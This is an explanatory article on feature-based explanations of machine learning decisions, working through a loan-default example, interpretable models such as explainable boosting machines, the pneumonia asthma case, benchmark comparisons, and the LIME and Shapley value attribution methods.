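# Feature-based explanations of machine learning decisions

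## Features and why explanations are stated in them

A feature-based explanation of a machine learning decision describes which inputs affected the decision, in which direction and by how much. Machine learning fits a rule to past cases so that the rule can estimate an unknown outcome in new ones. The fitted rule is the model, and its output for a single case is a prediction. A feature is a measured or computed input to the model. Google's introductory course gives the example of a spam filter, whose features might include the words in an email, the sender's address and the time of day. In an image classifier, the features are usually the brightness values of individual pixels. The number of features can range from one in a small project to millions in a large one.

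### A loan application, from raw data to prediction

Suppose a bank wants to estimate the chance that a loan applicant will default, or fail to repay. The applicant's raw record consists of payslips for $4,000 a month, a credit report with $1,800 of monthly debt payments, and two years of repayment dates. A simple model cannot take these documents as input, so the bank's analysts compute three features from the record, a step called feature engineering. They multiply the monthly pay by twelve to get an annual income of $48,000. They divide the monthly debt payments by the monthly pay to get a debt ratio of 0.45. Finally, they count the late payments and find three.

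The bank's model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability:

log-odds of default = −2.5 − 0.02 × income (in thousands of dollars) + 4 × debt ratio + 0.5 × late payments

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, so that zero means even odds. For this applicant the total is −2.5 − 0.96 + 1.8 + 1.5 = −0.16, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 46%. The bank refuses anyone above 20%, and it refuses this applicant. An applicant with average values on all three features would score −2.0, a risk of 12%. The gap between the two scores divides neatly among the features:

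| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($ thousands) | 48 | 60 | −0.02 | +0.24 |
| Debt ratio | 0.45 | 0.30 | 4 | +0.60 |
| Late payments | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | +1.00 |

The last column is a feature attribution, a list with one number per feature that divides credit for a single prediction among the features. The list compares the prediction with a baseline, which here is the average applicant. Dividing the credit is easy in this case because the model is additive, meaning that its output (on the log-odds scale) is a sum of separate functions of single features. When a model is not additive, analysts need a rule for dividing the credit, and the best known is the Shapley value from game theory. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) uses the same setting to explain that such lists are meant to show how influential each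 feature was in the decision on a specific applicant.

The list is a local explanation because it concerns a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behavior across a whole population. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* uses this distinction to organize the field. The weight of 0.5 on late payments is global because, for every applicant, one more late payment multiplies the odds of default by about 1.65. The contribution of +1.00 is local, and it would be negative for an applicant with no late payments.

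Income and the debt ratio are also correlated, which here means that each carries information about the other, whatever the form of the dependence. Income is the denominator of the debt ratio, so a change in one usually brings a change in the other. If the applicant's pay rose by $1,000 a month and the debts stayed the same, income would become $60,000, the debt ratio would fall to 0.36, and the predicted risk would drop to 32%. If an analyst instead changed only the income figure and left the ratio at 0.45, the risk would drop to 40%. Either drop could arguably be called the effect of income, and the formula alone does not determine which one an explanation should report.

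### What the model and its reader have in common

Explanations come in many formats, but most are statements about a model's inputs. A coefficient, for example, gives the change in the score for each extra late payment. A split in a decision tree tests a feature, such as whether the debt ratio exceeds 0.40, and a rule combines several such conditions. One common importance score measures how much a model's errors grow when an analyst shuffles a feature's values among applicants. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. For example, with no late payments, this applicant's predicted risk would have been 16% and the bank would have approved the loan. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) write in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that explanations use "the language of the model features".

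Explanations are stated in terms of features, the model's inputs, because people can understand the inputs even when they can't follow the computation. A single prediction by a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, too many for anyone to follow. But a loan applicant knows what a late payment is and can check the bank's count against their own records. This works only if the reader understands the features, which is why Zytek and colleagues hold that models are only as interpretable as their features.

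Stating explanations in terms of features is also practical, because an analyst who cannot see inside a model can still change its inputs and watch the output. Covert (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods, some of them very widely used, all simulate removing features and measure the effect. Covert connects this procedure to what psychologists call subtractive counterfactual reasoning, in which people judge the importance of something by imagining it absent.

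Feature-based formats also dominate in applied research. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 58 studies that showed users feature importance, 36 of them with no other type of explanation, and 14 that used examples. These counts reflect what researchers chose to test, which may not be what doctors or patients would have asked for.

Explanations can also be stated in terms other than features. Some methods identify the training examples that most influenced a prediction, an approach that *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists alongside feature attribution. Others describe a network's internal parts, for instance by finding the kinds of image that one neuron responds to most strongly.

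### What people ask of an explanation

A statement about inputs can be easy to produce and still be a poor explanation. Miller (2017) wrote in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most researchers in the field had relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and identified several findings relevant to software.

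People ask contrastive questions, meaning they ask why one thing happened rather than another. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls the event that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. The foil often goes unspoken. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because heat would explain either action equally well. A refused loan applicant who asks "why?" may likewise mean why the bank refused rather than approved, why it refused this applicant and approved a colleague, or why it refused now after approving a loan two years ago, and each question has a different answer even when the model is the same.

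Explanations are also selective, in that people pick one or two causes from very many and rarely expect the complete set. They are social too, because the explainer fits the account to what the listener already seems to believe. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) reach a similar position from statistics in *Interpretable machine learning*. They count an interpretation as relevant only if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem, and observe that a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different account of the same genomic model. Miller also notes that citing causes satisfies people better than citing probabilities. Even if the model is accurate, telling the applicant that 46% of similar borrowers default would explain very little.

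A list of feature contributions supplies some of this, since it contrasts the applicant with a baseline, which in the table above is an average borrower. The analyst could instead choose an approved applicant with the same income, a debt ratio of 0.40 and no late payments, whose predicted risk is 13%. Against that baseline, income contributes nothing, the debt ratio +0.20 and late payments +1.50. Income has dropped out of the explanation, even though the model and the refused applicant are the same. Choosing a baseline therefore means choosing a foil, and the applicant may have had a different one in mind.

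The bank can easily imitate how people select causes by printing only the largest contributions. Molnar's digest of Miller's review, *Human-friendly Explanations*, recommends giving one to three reasons. But people also favor abnormal causes, and contributions alone do not show how unusual a value is. Molnar's example is an expensive house with two balconies. Even if the balconies contribute no more to the predicted price than the floor area or the neighborhood, they may be the better explanation because they are unusual. The applicant, the loan officer and the auditor also all get the same list of numbers unless a person or another program adapts it for them.

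Miller distinguishes attribution, which extracts and displays the causes of a decision, from explanation, which the listener still has to build from those causes. Molnar recommends giving the full list of causes when the law requires every influencing factor or when a developer is debugging a model. It is unclear how far findings about human conversation apply to software. Miller cites an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect the same kind of explanation from them as from people. This is plausible for a robot or a chatbot, but less obviously true of a credit score.

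### Three questions that sound alike

People who want a causal explanation may want the causes of the model's score or the causes of the outcome it predicts. Late payments caused the applicant's high score, because the formula adds 0.5 for each one, but that doesn't show that they cause default. A feature can matter because the model uses it, because it predicts the outcome, or because it causes the outcome, and it can matter in one of these senses and not in the others.

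In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) make the differences exact by asking what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. Here X is the feature, Y is the outcome and f is the model.

- The model does not use X if the output of f stays the same for every value of X while the other inputs are fixed. This is a fact about f, and no data about borrowers bear on it.
- X does not help to predict Y if, once the other features are known, X carries no further information about Y. Raskutti and colleagues separate this from the case in which X carries no information on its own. Suppose that two people each toss a coin and Y records whether the results differ. Either coin alone is uninformative about Y, but together they determine it.
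- X does not cause Y if setting X to one value or another would leave the distribution of Y unchanged. In the notation of causal inference, P(Y | do(X = a)) = P(Y | do(X = b)) for all values a and b, where "do" marks an intervention as opposed to an observation.

The answers can differ for a feature such as an applicant's postcode. The bank's model does not use postcode, because it is not among the inputs. Postcode may still help to predict default if it reflects local job losses that the three features miss. Moving house, however, might not change anyone's ability to repay. The same difference complicates fairness, because a bank that deletes a protected attribute such as sex guarantees only that the model does not take it as an input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the predictions may still depend on it through correlated features.

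Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, built small artificial datasets with known causes and compared those causes with the output of a standard attribution method. The method gave high importance to a feature that was an effect of the outcome, although changing that feature would not have changed the outcome. In lending, for example, a call from a debt collector is an excellent sign of default, but blocking the call would not prevent the default. The method also gave low importance to a cause whose whole effect passed through a second feature that the model also had. Losing a job, for instance, leads to default largely by cutting income, so a model that already has up-to-date income may gain little from employment status.

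Under some conditions, the questions have the same answer. For example, Raskutti and colleagues prove that if someone assigns a feature's values at random, the feature is statistically unrelated to the outcome exactly when the feature has no causal effect on the outcome. Nobody assigns incomes at random, so a bank cannot rely on this result.

Making a model readable does not ensure that its weights reflect causes. In the experiments of *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), transparent models gave substantial weight to a personnel variable that had no causal link to the target, because both were related to size. The models predicted test cases well but answered what-if questions badly. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) accepts this gap between prediction and causal inference, and argues that a model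 can be worth interpreting even if it has no causal reading, since one model need not serve both goals.

Answering causal questions requires assumptions that cannot be derived from the data. Flaxman and colleagues trained a neural network on synthetic tables to estimate the effect of intervening on each feature. On new synthetic data with linear relationships, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, compared with 0.62 for a baseline that used only each feature's correlation with the outcome. The network's correlation fell to 0.74 when some common causes were hidden, a problem that is hard to rule out in lending.

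Which question to answer depends on who is asking. Chen and colleagues argue that a refused applicant needs an account that is true to the model, because the bank's model produced the refusal. They contrast this with a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response, who wants to learn about nature and cares very little about any particular model. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, likewise warn that importance methods differ in what their results mean, so analysts must match the method to the use.

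### Four views

Researchers hold four broad views on how to use features to explain decisions. Some think people should build models whose use of each feature a reader can inspect directly, as with the bank's formula. Others accept any model, however complicated, and divide its prediction among the features afterwards. A third group works on the features themselves, so that each input means something to its reader before anyone tries to explain a prediction. A fourth group distrusts general-purpose lists of features and prefers to answer a specific question about the model, such as what change would have turned a refusal into an approval. A bank could follow all four approaches at once for a loan model with three familiar inputs. The groups disagree about correlated features, about inputs such as single pixels that mean nothing to a person, and about whether explanations help the people who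 receive them, such as professionals making a decision or applicants trying to challenge one.

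## The case for models whose use of each feature can be read

One way to explain a decision is to use a model simple enough to be its own explanation. The best-known advocate of this approach is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she asked organizations to stop using models that nobody can read wherever an error can seriously harm someone. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction between high and low stakes. Researchers developed machine learning mostly for problems such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a few errors do little harm, whereas in a high-stakes decision even one false negative may be unacceptable.

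### Why a separate explanation can mislead

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that reproduces most of an opaque model's behavior. If the two agreed everywhere, the bank could discard the opaque model and use the simple one. So if the bank needs the opaque model, the explanation must be wrong about it in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a refused applicant cannot tell whether their case is among the 10% it gets wrong.

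Two models can also make the same predictions from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica's model described a pattern in the scores without showing how COMPAS computed them.

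The argument that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations that imitate a whole model. A statement about one prediction can be incomplete and still true. The bank can rerun the model without the late payments to check whether it would have approved the applicant. Rudin objects to such counterfactual explanations for a different reason: they do not help people combine a score with information from outside the database. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Many judges may not know this, but they would see it if they could read the formula. Models with many inputs are also more prone to data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

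Rudin proposes that regulators forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organizations to report how well readable models perform on the same task. Rudin concedes that companies have little reason to offer readable models voluntarily, because it is hard to charge for each use of a formula that anyone can copy.

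### What a reader can see in each kind of model

A linear model, such as the bank's formula, has one weight per feature. A scoring system is a linear model with few features and whole-number weights, so that a person can add up the score by hand. Rudin gives an example, fitted by an algorithm, that predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. Its five terms include one point for two or more prior arrests, one point for being 18 to 24 at release, and minus one point for being 40 or older. A score of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50%, and 2 means 73.1%. Each point adds exactly 1 to the log-odds.

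A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features, and a reader can trace any prediction from the first test to the last. The same feature may matter on one branch and not on another, so a tree can express combinations that a linear model misses. A rule list is a tree in which each test either gives a prediction or leads to the next test. Rudin discusses one that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses, and predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

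An additive model keeps the sum of a linear model but replaces each straight line with a curve. A line has to treat every extra $1,000 of income alike, whereas a curve can be steep below $50,000 and flat above $80,000. Suppose that the bank refits its loan model in this form. For the refused applicant from the previous section, a loan officer reads one value off each curve and adds them to the intercept, the score of an applicant whose three contributions are all zero:

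log-odds of default = −2.0 + 0.8 (income) + 0.9 (late payments) + 0.3 (debt ratio) = 0

The predicted risk is therefore 50%. The sum is both the model's computation and a complete explanation of it. However, the contributions add up only in log-odds. If the officer adds income first, its +0.8 raises the risk from the intercept's 12% to 23%, or 11 points. If the officer adds income last, the same +0.8 raises the risk from 31% to 50%, or 19 points. A bank that reports contributions in percentage points therefore has to choose an order or some other rule for dividing the total.

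### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

Statisticians have long fitted additive models with smooth curves called splines. The most widely tested modern version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes an EBM's predictions as a sum of feature contributions, which makes the explanation of any single prediction exact.

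Training starts from a constant. The algorithm takes the first feature, say income, and fits a very small decision tree that uses only income to predict the model's remaining errors. It adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the model, does the same for late payments and the debt ratio, and then returns to income. After thousands of rounds, it adds up all the income trees. Because each tree used only income, their sum is a single curve, which the software stores as a lookup table. The algorithm repeats the procedure on many random resamples of the data, averages the results, and uses the spread between resamples to calculate error bars for each curve. For the best accuracy and readability, *InterpretML* (2019), the paper on the EBM software, recommends 5,000 rounds, 100 outer resamples and a fraction of 0.01.

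Some effects depend on two features at once. Late payments might matter more for an applicant who is already deep in debt, and no pair of separate curves can express that. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used additive models with pairwise terms, which have the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, g converts it to log-odds when the outcome is yes or no, β₀ is the intercept, each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair. The algorithm fits the single curves first, ranks all pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors, and keeps the best few, choosing how many by testing on held-out data. A reader can inspect each surface as a heat map. With these pair terms, the model is no longer strictly additive. A pairwise contribution of +0.2 belongs to late payments and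 the debt ratio jointly, so anyone who wants one number per feature must decide how to split it.

### The pneumonia model

The case that advocates of readable models cite most often began in the mid-1990s, when a large project in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived.)

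The project also tested a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule made no medical sense, but it matched the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had made their risk look low.

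The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired it, for example by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected it because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive care and appear to be at low risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead, in which anyone could see and change the weight on asthma.

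Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairwise terms to 9,847 patients from the same project and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 46 features and 10 pairwise terms, few enough for a doctor to look through all the graphs. The asthma graph again showed lower risk, and an expert could repair the model by setting that graph to zero or redrawing it. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed these patterns, which may have the same cause. The heart rate graph was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because staff had entered normal heart rates as zero, leaving no recorded values in that range.

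The model learned the asthma pattern despite being readable, but its readability allowed someone who knew medicine to notice the pattern. No one could have found the problem from the data alone. The data also do not contain the correct curve, because collecting it would require leaving asthmatic patients untreated. Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. In later slides, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care that patients actually receive.

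### How much accuracy readable models give up

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to predict loan defaults with an opaque model and explain it afterwards. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well, and an additive model from her own team won a prize. Her explanation is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that a large set of such models (the Rashomon set) probably includes a simple one. The medical results support her claim. On the pneumonia data, the additive model with pairwise terms had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest. On a much larger hospital dataset, it matched boosted trees at 0.783.

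A few datasets cannot settle a general claim. The widest recent comparison is TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 tabular datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its leaderboard of 99 entries from the end of October 2026. The leaderboard ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess, with a random forest on default settings fixed at 1,000.

| Method | Elo | Comparisons won | Average gap to the best method's error |
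|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 95% | 4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,410 | 62% | 17% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 45% | 21% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 36% | 23% |
| Linear model | 988 | 19% | 34% |

All the entries except Kumo-Tabular are tuned versions that combine several fitted models. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read, scores 1,220. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, on average. On this measure, the EBM is a little behind LightGBM and slightly ahead of the random forest. The linear model is far behind, so much of the accuracy lost by using a readable model comes from restricting it to straight lines. On the 13 datasets with a numerical outcome, the EBM does worse, with an Elo of 1,150 against 1,515 for LightGBM.

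The larger gap is with tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. Given a new dataset's labeled rows, they predict the missing outcomes without further training. LightGBM was 37 points behind the leader when *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, and it is now almost 550 behind. Rudin wrote when boosted trees were the standard to beat on this kind of data, and her claim that little accuracy is lost fits a comparison with them much better than one with foundation models.

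Readable models do better on some other collections of datasets. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that EBMs outperformed XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, on a set of regression problems from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks, whereas XGBoost ranked higher on TabArena's regression datasets. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a new spline model with pairwise terms on 300 datasets, where it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. They also held out whole regions of the data in 40 regression problems, so that the models had to predict for kinds of cases absent from their training data. The spline model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, which would matter to a bank that starts lending to a new group of customers. But the model starts with a term for every pair of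 features, which for 50 features means 1,225 surfaces, and probably no one would read them all.

Rudin also replies that benchmarks measure accuracy on fixed data, whereas analysts in practice can correct the data after reading the model. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from fixing problems that readable models had exposed. Her claim is plausible, and the heart-rate graph is a similar discovery. But the grid project is one researcher's experience, and none of these benchmarks tests the claim. For a bank, the practical course is probably Rudin's weaker proposal, which is to fit both kinds of model to its own loans and report the difference.

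### Images and text

None of this carries over easily to images. A reader would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel, and Rudin agrees that using only a few pixels makes no sense. She points to neural networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. One such network identifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-colored sparrows, and it adds up the similarities to reach its answer. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they derive from. A reader can follow the final sum but can't see why two patches were rated as alike, because a deep network still computes each similarity. Text poses a related problem. A word's contribution depends on the words around it, so a fixed curve for each word would miss much of the meaning.

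### When there are too many features to read

A model can have a readable form and still be too long to read. The larger hospital dataset in the study by Caruana and colleagues had 3,956 features for each patient, and the additive model that predicted who would return to the hospital within 30 days had more than 4,000 terms. A doctor could understand the graph of any one term in seconds, but no doctor will look through thousands of them. Linear models have the same problem, and researchers in child welfare have worked with one that has over 400 features.

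Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms separately for each patient, since usually fewer than 100 matter to any one person. For a patient with a 93% risk of returning, the top four terms were all counts of inpatient stays, over the patient's whole history and over the last 12, 6 and 3 months. These counts overlap and are correlated, so retraining the model can change how much each one contributes. The list helps a doctor understand one prediction but is a poor way to audit the model. The graphs revealed the asthma pattern because people could look at all of them. Asthma would never have appeared near the top of a list of the terms that most increase a patient's risk, because the model had learned that it lowers risk.

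Advocates of sparse models, which use as few terms as possible, give a more direct answer. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, and favors algorithms that minimize

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where size is, for example, the number of rules and λ is the price of each one. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best model of this kind is a hard computational problem, because the number of possible rule lists is enormous. The algorithm behind the three-rule list solved it for the Broward County data in under a minute by proving that it could skip most of the candidates.

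Recent tests suggest that shorter models need not be much less accurate. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared models with a capped number of terms to boosted trees on 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial. The short models came within 1.4 AUC points on average, with 14 to 28 times fewer components. EBMs were slightly more accurate than the short models but needed much larger lookup tables. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods on 216 real datasets. Trees optimized for sparsity were much smaller than ordinary decision trees and nearly as accurate. They took roughly 100 times as long to train, but that matters little for a loan model that a bank refits once a year.

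Sparsity reduces the number of terms a person has to check, but does nothing to make each term understandable.

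## The case for attributing any model's prediction to its features

A bank can also train whichever model predicts best, then divide each prediction among the features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argued that an explanation method should work on any model, because many of the most accurate models are unreadable and analysts will want to explain future ones too. Methods from 2016 can indeed explain the predictions of tabular foundation models, which did not lead any benchmarks that year, because these methods only need to run a model on altered inputs. The result is always a list of attributions, so an analyst can compare a neural network with boosted trees by putting their lists side by side.

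Attribution is also useful for readable models, because it can provide a way to split a pairwise term between two features and to state contributions in percentage points. The best-known methods do both with rules that follow from axioms, which are properties that any acceptable division should have.

Suppose that the bank replaces its formula with several hundred boosted trees that use only income and the debt ratio. For the refused applicant, who has an income of $48,000 and a debt ratio of 0.45, the trees predict a risk of 40%. An analyst wants to know what the model would predict from income alone. The trees need both inputs, so the analyst keeps the applicant's income, borrows debt ratios from many other applicants, and averages the predictions. Repeating this for each combination gives four numbers:

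| Features kept at the applicant's values | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Income | 26% |
| Debt ratio | 24% |
| Income and debt ratio | 40% |

The rule that produces these numbers is a value function. This one fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, and a rule that took the known ones into account could give different numbers if the features are correlated. Income alone adds 6 points to the average risk and the debt ratio alone adds 4, but together they add 20. The remaining 10 points appear only when the two values occur together, and attribution methods differ in how they divide them.

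### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It fits a small linear model to the complicated model's behavior near a single case. The linear model only has to be right near that case, and it may be wrong about most others.

The software first describes the case in parts that a person can recognize, each of which can be present or absent. For a text these are words, and for a picture they are patches of similar pixels. It then makes thousands of copies of the case with random parts removed, and runs the original model on every copy. Each copy gets a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Finally, the software finds the linear model g that minimizes

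Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is a copy, f(z) is the original model's output and g(z) is the linear model's output. To keep the explanation short, it limits g to a fixed number of terms. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

For the loan applicant, suppose the copies include all four combinations equally often and the weight halves with each replaced feature. The best linear model starts at 15.6% and adds 12.7 points for income and 10.7 for the debt ratio. Its total is 38.9%, slightly below the real prediction of 40%, because no sum of two separate terms can match all four predictions. The answer also depends on σ. If the weight falls to a tenth with each replaced feature, income gets 15.1 points and the debt ratio 13.1. Neither the bank's data nor its model determines which weighting is right.

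Even an approximate list can expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. As with asthma in the pneumonia model, a person who knew the subject could see the problem at once, but unlike that model, this one could not be read directly.

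Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. And if the model's output bends sharply even close to the case, no linear model will fit it well, although the software can measure and report the poor fit. The random copies also add uncertainty to the explanation itself, a problem that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

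### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among players who contributed different amounts. Štrumbelj and Kononenko first applied it to machine learning in 2010, according to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*. The features are the players, any set of known features is a coalition, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

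The rule reveals the features one at a time, credits each feature with the change it brings, and averages over all possible orders. Two features have only two orders:

| Order | Income | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 26 − 20 = 6 | 40 − 26 = 14 |
| Debt ratio first | 40 − 24 = 16 | 24 − 20 = 4 |
| Average | 11 | 9 |

Income therefore gets 11 points and the debt ratio 9, which add up to the 20-point difference. For any number of features d, the Shapley value of feature i is

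φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the value function's output when only those features are known. The second bracket is the change in v when feature i joins S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

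With three features the weights are no longer equal. The lecture slides of Interpretable Machine Learning work through a random forest that predicts 2,573 bicycle rentals for a day, against an average of 4,515. Learning the humidity changes the prediction by +120 if nothing else is known (weight 2/6), +91 if only the wind speed is known (1/6), −27 if only the temperature is known (1/6), and −50 if both are known (2/6). The weighted sum is +34, so humidity's share is positive even though learning it last lowers the prediction. Temperature gets −1,654 and wind speed −322, and the three shares add up to −1,942, the difference between the prediction and the average.

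In percentage points, the earlier additive model's contributions depended on the order in which they were added, and the same averaging removes that dependence. Averaging over all six orders gives income 15 points, late payments 17 and the debt ratio 6, which add up to the 38 points between the intercept's 12% and the predicted 50%.

### Why the axioms leave only one answer

Averaging over orders may look like an arbitrary compromise. The argument for it is that no other rule has all four of these properties:

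- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, each feature's share in the total is the sum of its shares in the two games.

The loan example shows why these properties determine the answer. An analyst can split the 20 points into 6 that appear whenever income is known, 4 whenever the debt ratio is known, and 10 only when both are known. The debt ratio is a dummy for the 6 points, so they all go to income, and the 4 points likewise all go to the debt ratio. The two features contribute identically to the 10 points, so symmetry gives each 5. Additivity then gives income 6 + 5 = 11 and the debt ratio 4 + 5 = 9. Any value function splits into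 such pieces in exactly one way, so the argument works for any number of features.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied this result to explanation software. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, explain a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature. They then proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions within this class. The constant and the numbers must add up to the prediction, and a missing feature must get zero. The third condition, consistency, requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's number does not fall. They called these numbers SHAP values, for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

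Consistency is easy to violate. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) points out that the Saabas method, an earlier technique for decision trees, lacks it. The method follows a case down the tree and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature tested at that point. If a tree tested income first, the method would give the applicant's income 6 points and the debt ratio 14. If another tree made the same predictions but tested the debt ratio first, income would get 16 and the debt ratio 4. The explanation would depend on how the training algorithm happened to arrange the tests.

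Lundberg and Lee also asked people recruited online to divide credit in two simple games. In one, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won $5 because the highest individual score was 5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In the other, a sickness score was 5 with a fever or a cough alone but only 2 with both. In both games, people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the alternatives. The groups had only 30 and 52 people, who already understood the rules. The result suggests that the axioms match common ideas of fair division, but it doesn't show that the numbers help someone understand an unfamiliar model.

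The axioms also apply only after someone has chosen a value function. Given the four numbers in the loan example, they determine how to divide the 20 points, but not how the analyst should calculate those numbers.

### Putting the numbers into a sentence

The bank could give the applicant this explanation:

> Your predicted risk of default is 40%, compared with an average of 20% for all applicants. Your income of $48,000 accounts for 11 points of the difference, and your debt ratio of 0.45 accounts for the other 9.

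An analyst who reviews many cases would probably see a shorter version. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen for fraud analysts that shows the model's score, a bar chart of Shapley values and a few written reasons that the software derives from those values. The equivalent for the loan would be "income +11, debt ratio +9, baseline 20%".

Both versions divide up a difference from a baseline. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* recommends similar wording, that a feature's value contributed a certain amount to one prediction compared with the average prediction for the dataset. The 9 points attributed to the applicant's debt ratio are the average of the 4 points it adds when it comes first and the 14 it adds when it comes last. The 14 points are the fall in the average prediction, from 40% to 26%, when the analyst replaced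 the applicant's debt ratio with other people's. The attribution therefore does not mean that the applicant's risk would fall by 9 points if the debt ratio were lower.

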